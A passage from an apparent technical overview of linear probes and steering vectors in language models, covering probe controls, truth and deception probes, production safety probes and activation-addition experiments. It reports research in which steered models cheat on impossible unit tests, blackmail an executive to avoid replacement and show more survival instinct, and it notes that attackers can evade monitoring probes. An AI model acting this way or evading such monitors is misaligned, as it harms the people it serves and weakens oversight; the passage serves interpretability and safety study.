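A high R² does not prove that the model represents latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that it might represent only which country a place is in. Suppose the activation for any place in Norway contains the vector v_Norway, the activation for any place in Italy contains v_Italy, and all such vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The weights

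w = 65 v_Norway + 42 v_Italy + …

then give 65 for every Norwegian place and 42 for every Italian one. These are fairly accurate latitudes, but the geography comes from the labels used to train the probe. The model itself would have no map.

If this were the whole story, a probe trained without any Italian places would have no weight for v_Italy and could not locate Rome. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time, and did the same with American states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured the error for a place as the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they report:

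| Dataset | Left out | Error when included in training | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving out a period hardly changes the error for dates. For places, the error rises considerably but mostly stays well below chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates, which the probe must convert to latitude and longitude. However, a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result. If the model has a feature for Scandinavia, a probe that has learned where Sweden is will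 also put Norway in roughly the right place.

A probe might combine one latitude direction for cities with another for lakes, so they ran a similar test in which they left one kind of name out of training. The probes still located places of the missing kind fairly well. The exception was entertainment, where leaving out a type of work, such as books, raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271. The predicted order of the works remained largely correct, so the predicted dates seem to have been all too early or all too late.

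*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), a more recent analysis of the place and date data, suggests that one direction per coordinate is also too simple a description. It fits several functions of the release date, each readable as a weighted sum of activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. Together, these functions describe a curve through activation space instead of a straight line. The year can still be linearly readable, because the curve may advance steadily along one direction while bending in others. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't rule out a curved or circular representation.

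### A comparison over 113 datasets

Lee and colleagues list evidence that many other features are represented linearly, including political perspective, honesty and the sentiment of film reviews. Such a list may exaggerate how common linear features are, because researchers tend to choose features they expect to find. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues give a fairer picture. They tested probes on 113 yes-or-no questions and deliberately included difficult ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page.

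They compared five methods on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters: logistic regression, logistic regression on only the main directions of variation, an MLP, a method that looks up the most similar training examples, and one that combines many decision trees. They trained each method on up to 1,024 examples per question and chose among ten settings for it. Logistic regression had the highest test AUC more often than any other method. Probes worked best at layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and at layer 16 in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, about halfway through the network.

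The results differed widely between questions. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.99 on whether a historical figure was American, but only 0.75 on whether they were a politician and 0.70 on whether a common-sense statement was true. The paper mainly tested whether probes improve when they use the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. On average, the probes did not improve.

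Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a probe can succeed without reading the intended feature. They trained a probe to tell whether a text was written by a person or by ChatGPT. In their dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. When they applied the probe to millions of tokens of other text, it scored punctuation marks highest. Testing on held-out texts from the same dataset does not reveal the problem, because their endings differ in the same way.

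### How much do nonlinear probes add?

Comparing a linear probe with an MLP probe shows how much information the linear probe misses. For places and dates in Llama-2, it seems to miss very little. Across three model sizes and six datasets, the MLP was better in nine of the 18 cases and worse in the rest, and its largest gain in R² was 0.020.

An MLP can approximate any linear function, so with enough data and good training it should at least match the linear probe. But on headlines in the 7-billion-parameter model, the MLP's R² was 0.467, compared with 0.564 for the linear probe. Because the MLP did so badly, its result doesn't rule out further nonlinear information in the activations. The same caution applies to the 113 datasets, because 1,024 examples are few for an MLP.

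*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) illustrates the effect of data. It compares linear probes with two-layer MLPs on a dataset about misconceptions and another about concepts, with 12 combinations of model and test condition for each. It scores both using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight.

| Training and test examples | MLP better | Difference in macro-F1 (MLP minus linear) |
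|---|---|---|
| 565 | in 1 of 12 cases | −0.024 to +0.012 |
| 15,384 | in 12 of 12 cases | +0.007 to +0.032 |

With enough data, the MLP was consistently but only slightly better than the linear probe. Some information therefore can't be read with a weighted sum, but most of what either probe can find is linearly accessible.

The advantage can be more consistent for other features. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares probes that predict how important a step in a model's reasoning is. In most combinations of model and dataset, the best probe was an MLP that received the activations from all layers at once. It could combine information across layers, which a single-layer probe can't, so this result is only weak evidence on whether any one layer represents importance linearly.

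Othello remains the clearest case of a large gap between linear and MLP probes, and a better choice of feature eliminated it. This is a reason to look for other features when an MLP probe does much better than a linear one, before concluding that the representation is nonlinear.

### Where in the text to look

A language model's activations are spread over many tokens, so a probe also has to read the right ones. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers to multiple-choice questions given by DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. A linear probe was right 32 percent of the time at its best layer, and an attention probe 88 percent. The attention probe reached only 28 percent when trained on random labels, so it was not solving the questions by itself.

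An attention probe in its basic form computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ)

where hₜ is the activation at token t and v is a fixed vector. The weights aₜ are the softmax of q · hₜ for a second fixed vector q, so they are positive and add up to 1. The reading v · hₜ at each token is linear. Only the choice of tokens is nonlinear. The gap between 32 and 88 percent may therefore mean that the answer is readable at a few tokens whose position varies, which would be compatible with a linear representation at those tokens.

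The same problem arises when companies use probes to monitor their products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. A probe needs little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. The best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

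Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a long harmless passage can hide a short harmful one. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 20-token prompt but −0.94 in a 1,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues largely solved this by using the highest score, or the highest average over a short window, instead of the overall average.

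Their best probes also pass each activation through a small MLP before scoring it. The probes' success shows that information about a request's purpose is easy to extract from a deployed model's activations, but it is not direct evidence that the information is represented linearly. Attackers who adapt their prompts to a probe can still often evade it.

Probes used for monitoring may have few positive examples to train on, because the behaviour they are meant to detect may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam in Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B, using only one to ten positive examples. Training on hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positive ones, raised the average AUC of the five best types of probe by about 0.05 on both tasks. With 50 or more positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. Among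 Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on the larger models generally needed fewer positive examples to detect spam.

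## Does an accurate probe show that the model uses the direction?

A probe used to monitor a product only has to be accurate, but it is harder to draw conclusions about the model from that accuracy. The probe may have memorised its training data, or it may detect another property that correlates with the label. Even if it detects exactly the intended feature, later layers may not use that feature.

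### Any labels will fit

A linear probe on activations with d coordinates has d weights and one offset. For it to output the correct label (1 or −1) on each of n training activations, we need

w · hᵢ + c = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1, they have a solution for every choice of labels, provided the activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). In two dimensions, a straight line can split any three such points however we label them, but it can't always split four, as in the exclusive-or example.

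With 4,096 coordinates, a probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations. With 8,194 activations, it can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

Testing on held-out data normally reveals such memorisation, but not if the test examples repeat the training examples. When a probe classifies single words, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that has memorised a label for each word will do well on both.

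### Random labels and untrained models

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They trained probes on ELMo, a non-transformer language model, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

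| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe is not evidence that the activations encode information nonlinearly. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

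Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its random tag never changes, so the control task rewards memorisation more than the real task does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. This accuracy, and therefore selectivity, depends on how easily the probe can identify a word from its activation as well as on the probe's capacity.

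An untrained model is a useful baseline. Its layers have random weights but still pass on information about the input, which a probe can use. Comparing probes on the trained and untrained models shows how much of the accuracy comes from training, as with the probes on Othello-GPT.

Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels among the activations at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

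Kantamneni and colleagues' probe recognised ChatGPT's writing partly by its final punctuation. It would probably still have shown high selectivity, because random labels have no more to do with punctuation than with authorship. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent overview, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

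### Is it truth or something that resembles it?

This problem is particularly serious for probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method on LLaMA 30B. The probes were small neural networks, but linear probes face the same difficulty. They trained the probes on true and false statements about several topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on a topic they had left out. When that topic was scientific facts, the last layer's probe was right 82.6 percent of the time.

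They then negated the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 40.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. If adding "not" had never changed the probe's answers, accuracy would have been about 17 percent, because every answer that had been right would now be wrong. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 52.6 percent.

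Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second if one of them is close to 0. A probe for truth or a probe for the word "not" would satisfy both conditions. At the last layer, the trained probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to those with one. Across training runs, its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was between 50 and 57 percent. Burns and colleagues had normalised the activations to keep the probe from learning negation, but this didn't work here.

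More pairs would not fully solve the problem. "True and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" are also exact opposites, so their probabilities add up to 1. Labels don't solve it either, because people can confidently label only statements that are clearly true or false. Such statements tend to be easy to verify and widely accepted, and a probe may detect one of these properties instead of truth.

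### Plain and negated statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the question with simpler statements and linear probes on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Each of their main datasets follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". Other datasets negate these statements or join two with "and" or "or". They chose the false countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in another country.

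To find out where to probe, they gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13B model, replacing activations at the end of the sentence, including its full stop, raised the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE". They therefore took activations from the full stop, at layer 15.

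In early layers of the 13B model, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were orthogonal in somewhat later layers and eventually aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also represents whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are.

An invented example shows how this could produce all three patterns. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is k if the city and country are associated and −k if they are not.

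| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, k) |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −k) |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −k) |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, k) |

The difference of means is (2, 2k) for the plain statements and (2, −2k) for the negated ones. Their dot product is 4 − 4k², so the two directions are orthogonal if k = 1, nearly opposite if k is large, and nearly parallel if k is small. With k = 2, a probe using the direction from the plain statements would misclassify every negated one. Pooling all four statements cancels out the association and gives (2, 0), the truth direction.

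Training on statements together with their opposites did improve the real probes. Adding negated statements about cities helped mainly on negated Spanish translations. More surprisingly, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements correctly classified more than 95 percent of the non-negated Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models. The two datasets seem to share little apart from the distinction between true and false statements. Probes on the 7B model generalised less well.

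Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their truth probes merely detect probable text. They trained other probes on passages that ended in either the model's likeliest next token or its hundredth likeliest. These probes did well on the plain Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. (It is −0.89 for the negated translations.) Probability therefore can't explain the truth probes' results, though Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't tell from their data whether the probes detect truth or whether a statement is commonly believed or verifiable.

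A model might learn to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true ones, and false with false. The accuracy of a text so far therefore helped predict what came next, and the model learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

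Results on lies have been less encouraging, although lying is a different feature from stating a falsehood. A forum post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, tested probes on three datasets and five models. Their average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Another post, *Did you lie*, tested 13 models trained to lie. Detectors that read activations improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but did much worse when the lying came from training.

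### Does the model act on what the probe reads?

A probe may accurately detect whether statements are true by using information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting stock prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't what the uncle believes, since he buys shares based on his own predictions. Following a paper by Harding, they say that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it for its task, and it can misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. The second fails in the small version of Othello-GPT, where a probe can read the board from the activations but the model doesn't use it.

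Marks and Tegmark tested for use by adding the truth directions to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracting them for a true one, and asking the model whether the statement was true. Let PD be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They measured the effect on false statements by

(PD after adding the vector − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

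and the effect on true statements in the same way with the roles reversed. A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. They took the vectors from other datasets and tested them on the plain Spanish translations.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
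|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
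| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes from both methods classified the Spanish translations about equally well, but in the 13B model the difference-of-means direction changed the answers far more. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the translations, but made their directions less effective at changing the 13B model's answers.

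The lengths of the vectors may explain part of the gap between the methods. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For logistic regression, the resulting vector is the projection of the difference of means onto the probe's direction, so it can't be longer than the difference of means and is usually shorter. In the earlier example of French and English texts, logistic regression's vector would be (1, −1), with a length of 1.41, and the difference of means would be (2, 0), with a length of 2. In the 70B model, the methods differed much less, and logistic regression was sometimes slightly ahead.

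The last row of the table raises a more serious doubt, because a direction that separates likely from unlikely text changed many of the model's answers, even though it is a poor guide to truth in general. True translations are also probable, so making a statement seem more plausible could be enough to make the model call it true. The truth directions mostly did better, but a successful test on the negated translations, where truth and probability usually disagree, would be much stronger evidence that the model uses a representation of truth.

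A forum post on monitoring, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, makes a similar objection to any validation that detects a feature and then steers with it. A long enough vector along a direction that is merely correlated with the feature can push an activation across a decision boundary, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Steering therefore shows only that the model can respond to the direction, and testing whether the model relies on it requires removing it.

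### Directions that change over a conversation

Most of these experiments use short, isolated statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction keeps its meaning in a longer exchange. They asked Gemma 3 27B, their main model, yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn, took the activation at that word, and trained a logistic regression to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

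They then measured how well this direction separated the two answers to new questions:

margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

The margin is negative if the non-factual answers score higher overall. It became negative after an "opposite day" prompt and a few examples of reversed answers. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way. The probes may only have learned to identify the appropriate answer, which is normally the factual or ethical one.

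To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and kept the factual labels, so the new direction had to work in both situations. They then placed longer conversations before the questions, one in which a model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

The new direction still separated factual from non-factual answers on general science. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed. The model's own answers changed too, as shown by how often they were factual:

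| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The chakras are the clearer case, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about consciousness.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it had not. A conversation about consciousness in which Gemma wrote its own replies had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request changed the representation much less. After the chakras conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier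 answers, partly reversed the change. These results fit Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the same reversals, somewhat more weakly, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. In Qwen3 14B, the directions also reversed on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues could not test the effect of longer conversations on Qwen, because it answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly even without such a conversation.

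Specific statements moved from one side of the direction to the other, but the direction still worked for general facts at the same point in the conversation, so it had not simply changed sign. A fixed direction might still fit these results if the feature were redefined as "what the current character would assert", much as "mine" and "yours" replaced black and white in Othello. This could explain the general facts, since a character who believes in chakras may still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. But the new definition would need its own test, with labels for what each character believes.

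The redefinition would not help a lie detector much. A probe fitted to short prompts would classify the chakras answers as factual because the model now represents them that way. Fitting the probe to a wider range of prompts may not be enough, because including opposite day did not prevent the later reversals. The dataset in Lee and colleagues' definition of a linear representation therefore has to include the kinds of conversation the probe is meant for.

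Other studies support the same conclusion. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that the difference-of-means vector for truth changes in direction and length when the prompt includes additional context. Adding such vectors still reversed the labels in almost all cases in three of the four model families tested, with and without the context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona the prompt assigns to the model. The differences between the vectors corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering changed behaviour.

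*Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) studied probes and steering across a range of scenarios. According to Lee and colleagues, it covered six features, including sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Both methods worked best at the same middle layer. That helps researchers choose where to probe, but it doesn't show that the same direction works in every scenario.

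In their main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer, so those experiments can't show whether the factuality direction influences the model's answers. In a separate test, they fitted a direction at the token before the answer and used it to steer the model. Without a conversation, adding the direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakras questions. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely. On the consciousness questions, it shifted the answers the same way with and without the conversation.

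## What happens when a feature's direction is added or removed?

Let h be an activation, v a feature direction of length 1, and α a number that sets the strength. Adding the direction gives

h′ = h + αv

and ablating it gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The model then computes its remaining layers from h′ instead of h.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let two texts have the activations (2, 1, 3) and (1, −2, 0). Each text's reading is the dot product of its activation with v.

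| Intervention | First text | Reading | Second text | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | (1, −2, 0) | −1 |
| Add 5v | (5, 5, 3) | 7 | (4, 2, 0) | 4 |
| Subtract 5v | (−1, −3, 3) | −3 | (−2, −6, 0) | −6 |
| Ablate v | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2, 0) | 0 |

Addition shifts both readings by the same amount, so the texts still differ by 3. Ablation sets both readings to zero, which erases the difference. But if ordinary texts have an average reading of 4, a reading of zero makes every text look as if it had unusually little of the feature. To avoid this, one can instead set each reading to the average, m, with h′ = h − (h · v − m)v.

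### What linearity predicts

If an activation is b + Σ aᵢvᵢ, adding αvᵢ produces the activation of a text in which feature i is stronger by α and everything else is the same. The model should behave as it would on such a text. The effect should grow steadily with α and reverse when α is negative. The same vector should work in different contexts and leave other features unchanged. The hypothesis makes no clear prediction for values of α far larger than any real text produces, because the model has never processed such activations.

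Steady growth in the log odds of a behaviour produces an S-shaped curve in its probability. For example, if the log odds start at −2 and rise by 1 with each unit of α, the probability goes from 12 to 27, 50, 73 and 88 percent as α goes from 0 to 4. A curve that levels off near 0 or 100 percent therefore fits the prediction, but one that reverses direction needs another explanation.

### Getting a vector from prompts

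Two prompts are enough to make a steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the activations at the start of another prompt. Longer prompts give one difference vector per token position, and the shorter prompt is padded with spaces. This method, which they call activation addition, changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

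Finding a good pair of prompts took some trial and error. "Love" minus a blank prompt had no such effect on the same sentence. Subtracting "Hate" presumably helps by cancelling what the two words have in common. Turner and colleagues state that each published example is the most convincing of three attempts.

One experiment tested whether adding a steering vector merely inserts an extra word into the text. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector from layer 20 made the completions abusive, but adding the difference between the two words' input embeddings at that layer had very little effect. The layers in between therefore seem to build most of the direction, although input embeddings also have much smaller norms than later activations, which may explain part of the difference.

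As with word offsets, a single pair gives a noisy estimate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same two-option question followed by a different answer letter, one for the answer that shows a behaviour and one for its opposite. With n questions, the vector is

v = (1/n) Σ [h(question, matching answer) − h(question, opposite answer)]

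where h is the activation at the answer letter. This is the difference of means for paired data. The activation also encodes whether the letter is A or B, which cancels only if the matching answer is A about half the time.

### Layer and position

The effect of adding a vector depends on the layer. If it is added too early, the model may not yet have computed anything that uses the feature, and if it is added too late, few layers remain to act on it. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became weaker after that. At layer 6, over 90 percent of the completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 percent without the vector. For Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

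They also added the vector from layer 13 at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then.

Turner and colleagues add their steering vectors at the beginning of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every token after the user's message. Adding a vector at every token has a stronger effect but disturbs the text more. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit the vector's strength because large multiples made the writing worse.

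### How the effect grows with strength

Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on 50 new questions for each behaviour. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour when they subtracted the vector, left the model unchanged, or added the vector.

| Behaviour | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
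| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A seventh behaviour, refusal, also moved in the expected direction.

The effects have the right sign in five of the six rows, but they are lopsided. For survival instinct, adding the vector raises the log odds of the average by 1.15, while subtracting it lowers them by only 0.33. The other four of these rows show the same imbalance. The comparison is rough because averaging over questions can distort log odds, but it gives little support to the idea that equal steps have equal effects.

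Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, fell slightly whether the vector was added or subtracted, although Panickssery and colleagues write that the method steers all the behaviours consistently. The method did work for sycophancy when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote free-form answers. GPT-4 rated the sycophancy of these answers 0.26 on average with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with the vector added.

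Three settings are too few to show the shape of a curve. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, has more. Chen and colleagues (2025) had already applied the same method to character traits, calling the results persona vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues made vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies. They express a vector's strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations at that layer, so that strengths can be compared between layers.

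One test used seven programming tasks with unit tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could say so or cheat, for instance by writing code that works only for the test cases. Raising the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 percent. The same change in the "calm" vector reduced it from about 65 to about 10 percent.

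In another test, the model plays an assistant at a company that is about to replace it. It learns from emails that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test. The rate of blackmail was:

| Strength | "Desperate" vector | "Calm" vector |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 66% |
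| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| +0.05 | 72% | 0% |

However, vectors for opposite emotions tend to have a negative cosine similarity, and according to the logit lens, the "calm" vector directly lowers the score of the word "desperate". Adding the "calm" vector is therefore partly the same intervention as subtracting the "desperate" vector.

With the "angry" vector, blackmail was most frequent at a strength of about 0.025 and became less frequent above that. In the transcripts at a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with, and this may explain the drop. The representation of anger may well have grown steadily while a more extreme behaviour replaced the one being counted. This explanation came after the fact, but it shows why the rate of one behaviour can be a poor measure of a feature's intensity.

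### Ten times the maximum

Contrasting prompts can only produce directions for features that a researcher has thought of. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h by

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

which has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis. The directions dᵢ come out of training, and fᵢ(h) is a weighted sum of h's coordinates plus an offset, with negative values set to zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance.

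To steer with feature i, Templeton and colleagues clamp it to a value c:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

This is addition with a strength that varies by token so that the feature's value is always c. Setting c to zero removes the feature's contribution.

One feature is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. With this feature clamped to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version suggested spending ten dollars on the bridge's toll and wrote a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge.

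Features for computer code gave more precise results. One is active on many kinds of programming errors, from misspelled variables to division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Clamping it to three times its maximum activation made the model predict an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output a faulty program would have produced without its mistake. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. Clamping it to five times its maximum made the model say that a function that multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3, and explain that the function computes a sum.

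These effects match what the features respond to, and they occur in texts where the features would normally be inactive. But they appear when the features are set to values that no ordinary text produces. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the bridge feature corresponds to the bridge only at very high activation levels. Anthropic's own scoring rated the typical text that activates the feature as unrelated to the bridge.

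*Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that features become less specific when they activate weakly, and suggests several reasons. The model might use activation strength to represent confidence, related landmarks might weakly activate a landmark's feature, other features might interfere, or the autoencoder might separate the features imperfectly. Which explanation is right matters for linearity, because if scaling a feature's direction represents its intensity, a weak activation should represent less of the same thing. Clamping a feature at ten times its maximum can't test this.

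### Do other features stay the same?

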